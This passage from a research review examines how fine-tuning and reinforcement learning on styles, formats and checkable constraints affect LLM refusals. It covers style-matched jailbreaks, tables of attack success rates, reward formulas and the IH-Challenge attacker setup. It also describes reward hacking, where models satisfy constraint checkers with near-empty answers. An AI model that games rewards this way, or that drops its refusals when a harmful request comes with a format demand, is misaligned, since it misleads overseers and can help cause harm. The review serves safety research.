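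These examples pair a request for a certain form with an answer in that form, so the model practises obeying, which it did not do in the experiment with rewritten answers. The control is the style-free version, which covers the same topics without requesting a form.

Fine-tuning raised attack success rates in every case. Training on lists raised them the most overall, including on requests in other styles, and training on the original, variously worded instructions raised them the least. The increase was largest when the training style matched the style of the harmful request, and smaller when style-free examples replaced some of the styled ones. Putting the style words first or last made little difference, and repeating the experiment with news stories and legal documents gave the same pattern.

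A further check showed that the model had learned something about the kind of answer the user wanted, not just a phrase to react to. After training on requests that began "Create a list to", harmful requests for a list succeeded more often even when they used different words. The effect was much smaller for requests that shared only the word "Create" with the training data.

In a larger experiment, the researchers trained three models on 10,000 examples in each of six styles, with no refusals in the data. The table gives the change in attack success rate on harmful requests in the same style as the training:

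| Style | Qwen2.5 3B (points) | Llama 3.1 8B (points) | Gemma 3 12B (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | +26.9 | +28.0 | +7.5 |
| Poem | +29.1 | +39.4 | +28.2 |
| News story | +39.7 | +34.2 | +1.6 |
| Legal document | +70.5 | +56.7 | +43.7 |
| Shakespearean English | −6.0 | +13.2 | +16.0 |
| Code function | +11.4 | +36.0 | +2.9 |

Seventeen of the 18 changes are increases, but their sizes vary too much to support a general rule that training on a style breaks refusals in that style. Gemma barely changed after training on news or code. Qwen became slightly safer after training on Shakespearean English, perhaps because its rate of harmful answers to requests in that style was already high. The rate must have started above 50%, since another version of the training lowered it by 50.5 points. In a fourth model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which reasons before answering, the rate of harmful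 answers rose by only 6.3 points after training on news and 1.3 after training on legal documents.

The large increases are not necessarily due to style, because a model can lose its refusals without specializing in any one form. When the researchers trained the same three models on all of Dolly, a mixed collection of instructions, the attack success rate on the original harmful requests rose by 29.5 points for Qwen, 41.6 for Llama and 33.8 for Gemma. Llama's increase was larger than those from five of the six single styles, each measured on requests in the matching style. Training on Alpaca had a much smaller effect, with changes of +17.8, +4.8 and −0.3 points.

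A comparison between matching and non-matching requests is therefore more informative than the size of any single increase. The researchers give both figures for two of the Llama models:

| Training style | Change on the original harmful requests (points) | Change on harmful requests in the training style (points) |
|---|---|---|
| News story | +0.8 | +34.2 |
| Legal document | +52.3 | +56.7 |

The first column approximates *c − a* and the second approximates *d − b*. These matches are only rough because many of the original requests already contain some style words. For news stories, nearly all the damage was specific to the trained style. The average increase over all six styles was only 1.6 points, so the model must have become safer in some of the others. For legal documents, the average increase was 56.3 points, which means the training damaged refusals in almost every style. The study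 does not explain why the same recipe had such different effects on the same model.

### Obedience or a mistaken sign of safety

The competing-objectives view predicts the news result. Training strengthened the model's tendency to write news stories on request, and it weakened refusals mainly when a harmful request asked for a news story. Xiao and colleagues suggest instead that a model trained on thousands of harmless requests in one style comes to associate that style with harmless intent.

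In the earlier calculation, stronger obedience raises *k*, which favours any output that fits the format, including a refusal. A mistaken association instead raises *h*, the model's willingness to give harmful help when a request comes in that style, and would do so even if refusals fitted the format perfectly. The association theory belongs with the coverage view, because the fault lies in training data that contain many harmless news requests and no refused ones. It also fits the finding that a few refused requests in the same style largely prevented the increases.

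Both theories predict that refusals will weaken most when the training and test styles match, so comparing combinations of styles can't show which theory is right. It would help to count how often each model wrote its refusals as lists or news stories. If training had made the models more obedient, more of the remaining refusals should appear in the requested form. The researchers instead measured the quality of the models' answers to harmless requests. Quality improved in the trained style but generally got worse in the others.

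### Other explanations for the damage

Later studies of fine-tuning on harmless data mostly ignore format, but they help show what happens to refusals. *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal activity of Llama 3 8B before and after such training. Harmful and harmless requests remained easy to tell apart in that activity, so the model had not lost its ability to recognize harm. The training instead strengthened a pattern of activity that distinguishes answering a harmful request from refusing it.

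Guo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. In their fine-tuned Llama model, the internal signal for refusal words still strengthened from layer to layer, but the signal for compliant words rose earlier and ended higher. Copying the last layer's activity from the safe version into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. After training on 100 harmless examples, ten examples of refusals were enough to bring the attack success rate back to zero.

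The model still represents a refusal internally but complies anyway, which looks like competing objectives. This evidence supports a conflict between helping and refusing more than one between formatting and refusing, because the training data were ordinary Alpaca examples with no special emphasis on format. Practice at answering harmless requests was enough to make compliance outweigh refusal.

Guo and colleagues also challenge the gradient explanation. If similarity to the gradients of harmful answers caused the damage, training on the Alpaca examples with the least similar gradients should have been safe. Instead it gave an attack success rate of 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for random examples. They conclude that gradient similarity affects how bad the damage is but isn't needed to cause it. However, they describe ranking the examples only by similarity to harmful answers, and He and colleagues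 had already found that such a ranking fails unless it also accounts for similarity to refusals. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the simple version of the theory than against the version that includes refusals.

A larger study gives some support to the gradient account. For *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) calculated gradients for all 939,343 examples in the Tülu 3 fine-tuning data and removed the 20% that most resembled unsafe answers. Models trained on the rest were harder to jailbreak with automatically generated suffixes, with attack success falling by up to 22%. The removed examples were often arithmetic word problems, direct coding tasks or failed attempts to use a tool. The arithmetic recalls the earlier finding about mathematics. But these categories reflect task as much as format, and the filter removed them together, so the result doesn't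 isolate the effect of any one of them.

The findings also differ on which answers are dangerous. Guan and colleagues found that very short answers severely damaged Llama 2, while Zhang and colleagues found that the riskiest examples for newer Llama and Qwen models tended to be open-ended questions with longer answers. Training on a word limit might therefore harm one model but not another. Length may also be only a proxy for something else, such as how much the usual opening of an answer differs from a refusal.

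### Training a model to answer what it first refused

*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) argues that harmless data become dangerous when they teach a model to answer requests it would at first have refused, not because of their format or gradients. For example, a model might mistakenly refuse an innocent question that sounds alarming. If training replaces that refusal with a helpful answer, the model may become less inclined to refuse in general.

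To test this, they altered harmless requests so that Llama 3.1 8B tended to refuse them, then trained it on the ordinary helpful answers. In one version, a superficial feature marked the altered requests, and the model could learn to ignore it without changing its behaviour elsewhere. After training, only 5% of its answers to harmful requests contained no refusal phrase. In another version, without such a feature, the figure was 69%. Before training, the model had refused similar shares of the training requests in the two versions, 94% and 91%. This scoring method can mistake nonsense for harmful help, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

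On this theory, most format training should be fairly safe, because models rarely refuse requests such as one for a recipe in JSON. The researchers also retested the 100 Alpaca examples that He and colleagues had picked out as most dangerous, many of which were lists. Llama 3.1 8B had refused only 2% of them before training. After training on them, its average harm score on AdvBench was 1.59 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.13 after training on ordinary Alpaca data. For two smaller models, the selected examples added 0.16 and 0.04 points.

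Wang and colleagues trained with LoRA, so their results don't establish that newer models avoid the problem with lists. In the small-data experiment by Guo and colleagues, LoRA did far less damage than full training, although the two methods also used different learning rates and batch sizes. LoRA can still weaken refusals. *RefusalGuard* (2026) used it to train Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, and both models became substantially less likely to refuse harmful requests. No study here has repeated the comparison between plain and rewritten answers on a current model with both training methods.

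That comparison is also the hardest result for this theory to explain. The random questions stayed the same, so before fine-tuning the model would have refused the same number either way. Changing only the answers to lists still raised the attack success rate by more than 40 points. Training a model to answer questions it once refused may be one way to damage its safety, but it can't account for the effect of the lists.

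### Loose styles and strict formats

The best evidence that format training can weaken refusals comes from lists and news stories, which are much looser than the formats that developers now train. No parser checks a news story, and the experiments didn't require an exact number of items or words, or check whether each answer met its constraints. The models were also mostly small, and none of the open ones had more than 13 billion parameters. Larger models may be better at separating "use this format" from "answer this request", but these experiments didn't test that.

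Training on a stricter format could weaken refusals either more or less than training on a looser one. A schema with no free-text field leaves less room for a refusal than a poem does, so training a model to follow it might weaken refusals more. But a model can learn to produce valid JSON by changing little more than its punctuation, while learning to write like a journalist also changes its vocabulary and tone, and perhaps its willingness to write any story it is asked for.

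The models in these experiments also learned by imitating pre-written answers, none of which was a refusal, so every example taught them to comply as well as to use a format. Reinforcement learning on checkable constraints doesn't have to teach compliance, because it can reward a formatted refusal as highly as a formatted answer.

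## Whether reinforcement learning on checkable constraints weakens refusals

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards a model's own answers when they pass a check, rather than giving it answers to imitate. RLVR on mathematics and code has had little effect on refusals. Rewarding format compliance may be riskier, because a harmful answer can earn the reward when a refusal doesn't.

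### Rewards for correct mathematics and code

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, compared eight trained models from the Qwen2.5 family with the versions they started from. Six were trained on mathematics or programming with RLVR, and two on mathematics with SFT. The researchers gave every model 1,418 harmful requests from five test sets. BeaverTails supplied 1,000 of these, and the rest covered topics such as hate speech and physical safety. An automated classifier labelled each answer as harmful or not.

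On average, RLVR lowered the share of harmful answers by 3.2 percentage points, while SFT raised it by 24.8. The results for individual models are less tidy. The last column below is calculated from the published rates, with each set weighted by its number of requests:

| Starting model | Training | Harmful answers on BeaverTails, before and after (%) | Change over all five sets (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
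| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 62.6 → 38.0 | −20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, mathematics (GRPO) | 62.6 → 52.6 | −8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR, mathematics | 26.1 → 28.2 | +2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 14.3 → 17.1 | +2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, code | 14.3 → 14.9 | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 9.9 → 15.7 | +4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (OpenThinker) | 9.9 → 27.5 | +15.2 |
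| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (s1.1) | 9.9 → 50.3 | +34.3 |

The average fall in harmful answers under RLVR comes entirely from the two runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. That model already gave harmful answers to most of the BeaverTails requests, so training had few refusals to weaken. In the other four runs, harmful answers rose by an average of 2.4 points. The 32B model's rise on BeaverTails is hard to explain by chance, but its rates on the other four sets changed by at most 2.5 points. These results suggest that RLVR has little effect on models that already refuse most harmful requests, though it may make harmful answers slightly more common.

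The comparison with SFT is also hard to interpret because the two SFT models were trained on different data from the matching RLVR run and improved far more. Their scores on MATH500, a set of competition problems, rose from 81.6% to 93.2% and 91.6%, while the RLVR run reached only 82.2%. Training that barely changes a model's mathematical ability might also have little effect on its refusals. A fairer test would train one model both ways on the same problems and compare the two versions at the same level of skill.

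None of these runs rewarded a model for following a format, and none of the harmful requests included a deliberate format requirement. The results are therefore evidence about reinforcement learning in general, and only indirectly about format training.

### Unanswered questions and longer reasoning

Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that RLVR tends to make models answer when they should abstain, and that the long written reasoning it encourages gives attackers more to exploit.

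Their own measurements concern factual questions. DeepSeek-V3 left 480 questions unanswered, compared with 81 for DeepSeek-R1, which had extensive reinforcement learning. Rewarding correct answers could produce this, since a guess sometimes earns the reward and admitting ignorance never does. But declining a question for lack of knowledge is different from refusing to help with a crime, and a model could stop doing the first while still doing the second. Reinforcement learning also isn't the only possible cause. In the Qwen2.5 32B family, the ordinary chat model left 2,492 questions unanswered, compared with 76 for a version trained on reasoning by SFT and 63 for a version trained by reinforcement learning.

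*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that reasoning can affect refusals. The researchers tested four sizes of Qwen3, which can answer with or without reasoning first, using the same weights. With reasoning on, the share of unsafe final answers rose from 31.7% to 40.8% in the 1.7B model. In the 8B model it rose only from 18.3% to 20.0%, a difference that could be due to chance.

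Comparisons of a model before and after constraint training should therefore keep the reasoning mode fixed, because a change in reasoning length could otherwise be mistaken for a change in the model's tendency to refuse. Cho and colleagues partly controlled for this by starting every answer with "Let's think step by step" before and after training. But that phrase is a mild prefill, and they found that removing it changed one model's harmfulness scores.

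### When a reward leaves refusals alone

Cho and colleagues also prove that RLVR can leave safety unchanged under certain conditions. They sort a model's possible answers to a request into kinds, and assume that each kind has a fixed chance of earning the reward and a fixed chance of being safe. Training maximizes the reward minus β times the drift from the starting model, so β has the same role as in the InstructGPT formula. If training finds the best possible balance between the two, the new probability of an answer of kind *r* is

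*p′(r) = p(r) × exp(g(r)/β) / Z*

Here *p(r)* is the probability of that kind of answer before training, and *g(r)* is its average reward. *Z* makes the new probabilities add up to one. Training shifts probability toward answers with a higher reward, and the shift is larger when β is small. Two kinds of answer with the same average reward keep the same odds relative to each other.

To find the effect on safety, let *s(r)* be the chance that an answer of kind *r* is safe, and let *w(r)* stand for exp(*g(r)*/β). The proof then gives

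*change in the share of safe answers = Cov(s, w) / E(w)*

The covariance and the average are taken over the starting model's answers. The covariance is positive if safer answers tend to earn more reward and negative if they tend to earn less. If reward and safety are statistically independent, the covariance is zero and the share of safe answers stays the same.

A reward for correct mathematics plausibly meets this condition. A request for help with fraud has no numerical answer to check, so the reward is zero for both a refusal and a harmful reply, and it does not push the model towards either.

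One important limit of the theorem is that it describes the ideal end point of training, which real runs don't reach. Cho and colleagues used a β of about 0.0001 for their 7B models, so at the end point the probability of a rewarded answer relative to an unrewarded one would have grown by a factor of exp(10,000). They stopped training long before the increase could get close to that size.

The theorem also covers only the requests used in training. The objective averages the reward and the drift penalty over those requests, so neither term directly controls the model's answers to any others. If a model is trained to follow formats only on harmless requests, we can't use the theorem to predict whether the habit will carry over to harmful ones, which is what the obedience view and its critics mainly disagree about.

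### A format reward on a harmful request

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the training data include a harmful request that demands a specific format. The starting model refuses 90% of the time, in ordinary prose that doesn't follow the format. The other 10% of the time, it gives a harmful answer that does. The program awards 1 for following the format and 0 otherwise, and β is 0.5.

Training multiplies the weight of the harmful answers by exp(1/0.5), or about 7.4, raising it from 0.10 to 0.74. The refusals get no reward, so their weight stays at 0.90. The harmful share becomes 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.90), or 45%. Safety and reward are not independent here, because only the harmful answers are rewarded.

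Small changes to the set-up give very different results:

| Situation | Reward for a refusal | Reward for a harmful answer | Harmful share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals miss the format | 0 | 1 | 45% |
| Refusals meet two of three constraints and earn partial credit | 2/3 | 1 | 18% |
| Refusals meet the format too | 1 | 1 | 10% |
| Harmful requests earn no format reward | 0 | 0 | 10% |

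The scoring rule also matters, because only the gap between the two rewards affects the result. A short refusal in prose may meet a word limit and include a keyword without being valid JSON. Pyatkin and colleagues' scoring would give it partial credit, which narrows the gap, as in the second row. Scoring that awards 1 only for meeting every constraint, as in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, would give it 0, as in the first row.

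This is the earlier obedience calculation in another form, with *k* equal to exp(1/β) when the reward is 0 or 1. The example shows the direction of the effect but not its likely size, which depends heavily on β. With β at 1 the harmful share would be 23%, and with β at 0.2 it would be 94%. Developers often set the penalty far below 0.2. Pyatkin and colleagues set it to zero in their base-model runs, so nothing in the objective held the model near its starting point. In practice, the length of training and the size of its steps do most to limit the change.

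Cho and colleagues also show that when reward and safety are not independent, the change in safety can't exceed the square root of the χ² divergence, another measure of how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. In the 45% example, that limit is 117 percentage points. No share can change by more than 100 points, so the limit rules out nothing in a case like this.

Whether the example applies depends on whether the training data includes harmful requests. Pyatkin and colleagues drew their requests at random from the SFT data for Tülu 3, which Latif and colleagues list among the open training recipes that include safety examples. Unless someone filtered them out, some harmful requests may have gone into the constraint training with a format demand attached. A checker that tests only the constraints would then have rewarded a harmful answer that met the demand but not a refusal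 that broke it. If the model refused such a request in all 16 attempts, it would still learn nothing harmful from it, because GRPO can only reinforce answers that the model writes. The danger is greatest for requests that the model already answers some of the time.

### Rewards that ignore the answer's content

The Tülu results showed that training on constraints alone can lead a model to put them before the task. Goldstein and colleagues report an extreme case in *LIFT*, where they trained Qwen2.5-7B on Pyatkin and colleagues' data and tracked its answers to 200 held-out prompts. By step 180, the reward had reached its maximum and the median answer had shrunk from 114 words to 28.5. By step 390, the median was 18 words. Some answers consisted only of the required keywords, and others had section headings with nothing under them or repeated one phrase at length.

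For comparison, they trained the same model on document-writing tasks in which most of the reward depended on the body of the document. A language model judged whether each section covered what the user had asked for, and code checked constraints such as keywords and language. The median answer length stayed between 389 and 533.5 words. No answers scored at least 0.8 out of 1 with fewer than 30 words, compared with 38% at the last evaluation of the constraints-only run.

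The two datasets also differ in their topics and layout, so the researchers tried a version closer to Pyatkin and colleagues' prompts, with no outline and every constraint applying to the whole text. Answers did not get shorter in this version either. The topics still differed, but the result makes it more likely that the content checks were responsible.

The neglect of content appears across several models and in work by more than one research group. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, trained Qwen3 models and Tülu 3 8B in five set-ups, using only constraint checks as the reward. The average score for meeting constraints on IFBench rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while a judge's rating of how well the answers addressed the request fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. They found signs of the same problem in leading models,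 where higher constraint scores tended to go with lower quality scores. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro explained a topic well when asked plainly, but when it also had to include exactly five numbers, it passed the check by replying only "No. 0 1 2 3 4."

None of this training targeted refusals, and it could affect them in either direction. To refuse, a model has to consider what the user wants, and a reward that depends only on form doesn't train it to do that. But a model that answers a harmful request with five bare numbers gives no harmful help. A judge would score that answer as safe, so the measured attack success rate might fall even as the model stopped refusing. A safety test of a constraint-trained model should therefore count refusals, harmful answers and empty answers separately. It should also include harmless requests, to show whether the model still does the task.

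Repairing the reward with a content check could create a different problem. If the check rewards covering what the user asked for, it also rewards complying with harmful requests. A refusal would miss that reward even if it met the format perfectly. Goldstein and colleagues took their topics from a list of important Wikipedia articles, which should contain few harmful tasks, but a developer who used real users' requests could not count on that.

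Yoon and colleagues propose a different repair, CALIF, that needs no judge. The program still rewards met constraints, but it adds a small bonus if the starting model assigns the answer about the same probability when the constraints are removed from the request. Suspiciously predictable answers, such as repeated phrases, earn nothing. Across the same five set-ups, the constraint score rose to 34.6% and the quality rating stayed level at 4.59.

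CALIF would probably favour refusals only slightly, even when the starting model would refuse the request. The bonus was only 0.1, a refusal that met none of the constraints would receive nothing, and a harmful answer in the right format would usually keep the ordinary reward. A long harmful answer might even receive the bonus, because the method averages over all the tokens and safety training mostly makes only the first few unlikely. These predictions still need testing, since Yoon and colleagues designed the method to protect quality, not safety.

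### Safety scores by training stage

Developers of open models sometimes release a copy from each stage of training, which lets outsiders look for the stage at which refusals weaken. Latif and colleagues did this for OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose main versions come in two branches, Instruct for ordinary chat and Think for reasoning. Each branch went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. They sent each copy harmful requests from two test sets, 436 from SORRY-Bench and 1,200 from AILuminate, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge the answers. These are the shares it judged unsafe:

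| Stage | SORRY-Bench (%) | AILuminate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0 | 35.4 |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Instruct, after DPO | 5.3 | 8.9 |
| Instruct, after reinforcement learning | 3.9 | 9.8 |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9 | 13.8 |
| Think, after DPO | 12.2 | 18.2 |
| Think, after reinforcement learning | 7.6 | 15.3 |

SFT coincided with most of the improvement in safety, and the unsafe share rose after DPO in both branches. The last stage, reinforcement learning, is the relevant one here because it included checkable constraints alongside other tasks. Yoon and colleagues found that in all three pairs of OLMo 3 models they compared, the version after reinforcement learning met more constraints than the version before it but gave lower-quality answers.

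Refusals did not drop sharply at that stage. The Think model became safer on both sets. The Instruct model gave about six fewer unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench and about eleven more on AILuminate. Both changes are close to the measurement noise. When Latif and colleagues ran the SFT-stage Instruct model twice with the same settings, its scores differed by 0.9 points on SORRY-Bench and 0.6 on AILuminate.

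This is mild evidence against the idea that any training on constraints weakens refusals. It doesn't isolate the effect of constraints, which were only part of the training mixture, and the other tasks may have offset any harm from them. The requests also included no special format demands. In the four-cell comparison, the scores roughly measure *c − a* for a mixed training stage, while the obedience view mainly predicts an increase in *d − b*.

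OLMo 3 also comes in versions that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with no SFT or DPO in between. These come closer to isolating the reward:

| Reinforcement learning from the base model | SORRY-Bench (%) | AILuminate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 39.0 | 35.4 |
| Instruction following | 10.3 | 13.9 |
| Mixed tasks | 20.2 | 25.8 |
| Code | 25.7 | 32.8 |
| Mathematics | 35.1 | 39.2 |
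| General tasks | 55.7 | 59.3 |

The version trained only on instruction following was the safest of the five. Its share of unsafe responses on SORRY-Bench was roughly a quarter of the base model's. Harmful compliance fell similarly, from 55.4% to 18.1%, when scored by a second judge, the one supplied with SORRY-Bench. Taken at face value, these results are the opposite of what the obedience view predicts.

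The result is hard to interpret, however. The base model had not been through the SFT and DPO stages, so it had few learned refusals for this training to weaken. A low unsafe share also does not show that the model refused often, because a judge that checks for harmful help will pass a useless answer. Constraint training produced many such answers in the *LIFT* experiment and lowered quality in Yoon and colleagues' runs. If that happened here, the model may have become safer mainly by becoming less helpful. The high figure for general tasks fits that explanation, since a reward for useful answers would tend to make harmful answers more useful too. Latif and colleagues do not report how often each version refused, and they caution that the versions differ in their training data as well as their objectives.

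None of these studies isolates constraint training in a model that has already learned to refuse. Tülu 3 8B would be a good candidate for that test, because Pyatkin and colleagues and Yoon and colleagues both started from the version that had been through SFT and DPO and trained it on constraints alone. The test would send the same harmful requests, with and without a format demand, to the versions from before and after constraint training.

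## Whether a model can learn to obey the format and still judge the content

Developers are unlikely to give up format training even if it does weaken refusals, because their customers need output that software can read. They could instead try to train a model to follow the format and refuse harmful requests at the same time. Experiments suggest that this works well when the safety data include requests in the trained format, and that it usually makes the model only slightly less useful. There is much less evidence on whether the protection extends to other formats or whether the refusals themselves follow the format.

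### A refusal in valid JSON

Suppose a user asks for an email that would trick a bank's customers into giving up their passwords, and demands a JSON object with one text field called "email". A well-trained model might answer:

```
{"email": "I can't write a message meant to steal passwords. I can explain how customers can recognize one."}
```

This answer can be parsed and gives no harmful help. A refusal in ordinary prose would be just as safe, but it would break a program that expects JSON. If the bank's own staff used the same format to ask for a notice warning customers about fraud, the model should write the notice in JSON. A model that refused both requests in valid JSON would have learned the format without learning to judge the content.

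Some formats, such as a forced choice among four harmful options, leave no room for a refusal, so the model has to break the format to refuse. The model should therefore refuse within the format if it can, refuse outside it if it can't, and never give the harmful answer.

### Fifty refusals in the matching style

Xiao and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning on lists, poems and news stories could weaken refusals, also tested a remedy called SafeStyle. They added 50 safety examples to 10,000 harmless ones, about half a percent of the data. The safety examples came from a public set of harmful instructions with refusals written by GPT-3.5. To create matched safety data, the researchers reworded the instructions to ask for the same style as the harmless data, so a model trained to write poems was also trained on refusals to 50 harmful requests for poems. For comparison, they trained other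 copies with the safety examples in their original, varied wording.

The table shows how fine-tuning changed Llama 3.1 8B's attack success rate on harmful requests in the trained style:

| Style | No safety data (points) | Ordinary safety data (points) | Matched safety data (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | +28.0 | −3.2 | −3.6 |
| Poem | +39.4 | +16.6 | −1.5 |
| News story | +34.2 | +4.5 | −8.2 |
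| Legal document | +56.7 | +9.6 | −8.6 |
| Shakespearean English | +13.2 | −6.9 | −34.0 |
| Code function | +36.0 | −1.7 | −8.4 |

With matched safety data, the model ended up safer than before fine-tuning in all six styles. For lists, though, ordinary safety data did almost as well. Matching made a much larger difference for poems, perhaps because people often ask for lists but rarely for poems. It also mattered more for the smallest model, Qwen2.5 3B. After training on legal documents, that model's attack success rate rose by 44.5 points with ordinary safety data and fell by 6.4 points with matched data.

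Matching added little on varied training data. On the mixed instructions in Dolly, Llama's rate fell by 3.7 points with ordinary safety data and by 4.5 with matched data. The method therefore seems most useful when training concentrates on one unusual form, as when a model is trained on thousands of schema tasks.

To test whether safety data made the models less useful, Xiao and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each model's answers to harmless requests with reference answers, adjusting for length. Fine-tuning on lists raised Llama's win rate by 8.6 points without safety data and by 7.0 with matched safety data. For poems, the gains were 16.8 and 16.6 points. The gain shrank most for Qwen on Shakespearean English, from 12.2 points to 6.5. Adding more than 50 matched examples made the model trained on lists even safer but less useful.

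Another defence in the same study limited how much fine-tuning could change the first few tokens of an answer. Llama's attack success rate then rose by no more than a point in any style, which fits the evidence that refusals depend heavily on an answer's opening. But learning a format often means opening answers differently, and with this defence the gain in usefulness from training on lists shrank to 2.9 points.

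The researchers also tested styles that the model had not trained on. When Llama trained on news stories with matched safety data, its average attack success rate across all six styles fell by 1.6 points, nearly all of it from news stories. If the published figures describe the same models, the average across the other five styles fell by only 0.3 points, and by 0.1 after training on legal documents. By the same calculation, ordinary safety data lowered the rate on the other styles slightly more, by 2.1 points after training on news stories and 3.0 after legal documents. These differences are small, but they suggest that varied safety examples may prepare a model better for an unanticipated format.

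SafeStyle shows that a model can learn a form and still refuse harmful requests, as Chen and colleagues' small fine-tuning test showed for multiple-choice questions. It doesn't show that the method works for stricter formats, or that the model refuses in the trained form. The attack success rate measures how often the model gives harmful help, so a model that answered every harmful request for a poem with a plain prose refusal would have a rate of zero.

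### A reward that puts refusals first

In reinforcement learning, the reward has to rank the possible answers correctly. For a harmful request with a format demand, let *S* be 1 if the answer is safe and 0 otherwise, and let *F* be 1 if it meets the format and 0 otherwise.

The next table compares four ways to combine them. Its last column uses the same β of 0.5 as the earlier format-reward example. In this invented case, the starting model refuses in plain prose 88% of the time, refuses in the required format 2%, and gives a harmful answer in that format the other 10%.

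| Reward | Formatted refusal | Plain refusal | Formatted harmful answer | Harmful share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *F* | 1 | 0 | 1 | 42% |
| *S + F* | 2 | 1 | 1 | 9% |
| *S × F* | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9% |
| *S(1 + F)* | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1% |

Rewarding the format alone puts the harmful answer above the plain refusal. Adding a point for safety only ties them, because the harmful answer gains as much from its format as the refusal gains from being safe. *S × F* has the same effect as *S + F* here, because only the differences between the three answers' rewards matter, and both formulas give the same differences. *S(1 + F)* gives credit for the format only if the answer is safe, which produces the order of preference described above.

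The choice matters even more when the format has no room for a refusal. If the starting model refused 90% of the time in plain prose and never in the format, the harmful share would stay at 10% under *S + F* and *S × F* but fall to about 1.5% under *S(1 + F)*.

A developer could also break the tie by giving safety more weight, as in 2*S + F*. But format training often sets several constraints at once. If each of five constraints earned a point, a harmful answer could earn five points, and safety would need a weight above five to outweigh them. Multiplying by *S* avoids this problem because an unsafe answer earns nothing, however many constraints it meets.

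*S(1 + F)* also has weaknesses. Code can check *F*, but *S* usually needs a language-model judge, and the model being trained can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. The reward also fails on harmless requests if *S* means only that an answer is safe, because a refusal in valid JSON would then earn as much as a useful answer. For those requests, *S* has to mean that the model helped. The recovery training described earlier discouraged needless refusals in this way.

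Some requests also call for something between full help and a refusal. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a question about the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display, which could come from someone planning a celebration or someone building a bomb. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give the most helpful answer it can within safety limits, and reports that this improved both safety and helpfulness more than refusal-based training did. A model trained this way might fill a JSON object with general safety advice and leave out the dangerous details. Rewarding such an answer properly would require a finer safety score than 0 or 1.

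### Training on constraints that an attacker tries to break

Researchers at OpenAI have shown that a model can become safer after reinforcement learning on checkable constraints. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) used such constraints to teach GPT-5-Mini the instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by their source. The system message, from the company that provides the model, comes first, followed by the developer of an application, the user, and any text that a tool such as a search engine returns.

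They define the rule using sets of answers. *B₀* contains every possible answer, and *Cᵢ* contains the answers that would satisfy source *i*. Going down the hierarchy, the set of acceptable answers changes as follows:

*Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ* if the two sets have any answer in common, and *Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁* otherwise.

A lower-priority instruction therefore counts only if the model can follow it without breaking a higher one. Suppose the system message forbids helping with fraud, and the user asks for that help in JSON. A refusal in JSON satisfies both the system message and the format demand, so the model should give one. If the user's schema permits only fraudulent content, no answer satisfies both, and the model should ignore the schema. *S(1 + F)* would rank the answers in the same order. This reasoning treats the format demand and the request for fraud as separate instructions. If they count as one,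 no safe answer can satisfy it, and the model may refuse in any form.

In each training task, a trusted source sets a rule, for example that the output must be valid JSON, contain the word "kiwi" or never reveal a certain PIN. Some tasks combine two to six of these rules. Others have the model find information in a message and report it in a strict schema. A Python program grades every answer, so the constraints are verifiable, and Guo and colleagues compare many of the tasks to IFEval.

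A second model, which has no safety guardrails, then plays a less trusted source and tries to make the first model break the rule. This attacker tests a message on the current version of the first model and uses the grader's score to revise the message, up to a fixed number of attempts. The attacks get harder during training because the attacker has to beat a model that keeps improving.

The researchers excluded jailbreaks from the training tasks because a program can't grade them objectively. They also give examples of mistakes by a language-model judge. In one, an attacker told the model to stop using JSON and the model replied in JSON anyway, but the judge declared the attacker the winner.

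These are some of the results for GPT-5-Mini:

| Measure | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness on 16 benchmarks | 84.1 | 94.1 |
| Tasks on which human attackers succeeded | 36.2 | 11.7 |
| Unsafe answers | 6.6 | 0.7 |
| IFEval-style rules in the system message | 92 | 96 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 83 | 83 |
| Win rate in chat against an older model, o1 | 71 | 66 |
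| Score for user preference | 46 | 40 |

The 0.7% figure comes from sensitive conversations like those on ChatGPT, with a written safety policy in the system message. The trained model was safer than the original GPT-5-Mini both with and without that policy. It apparently applied what it had learned about protecting PINs and JSON rules to a safety policy, although it had not trained on jailbreaks. However, its chat answers became somewhat less popular.

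This is strong evidence against the claim that any training on checkable constraints makes a model less safe. It is weaker evidence about ordinary format training. In a format jailbreak, the user's format demand conflicts with a safety rule, but in these tasks the format was often the trusted rule, and the attacker used a less trusted message to try to make the model break it. The model was trained to resist such messages, whereas Pyatkin and colleagues rewarded their models for meeting the user's constraints. Running the same tasks without an attacker would help show whether the safety gain came from the constraints or from practice at resolving conflicts.

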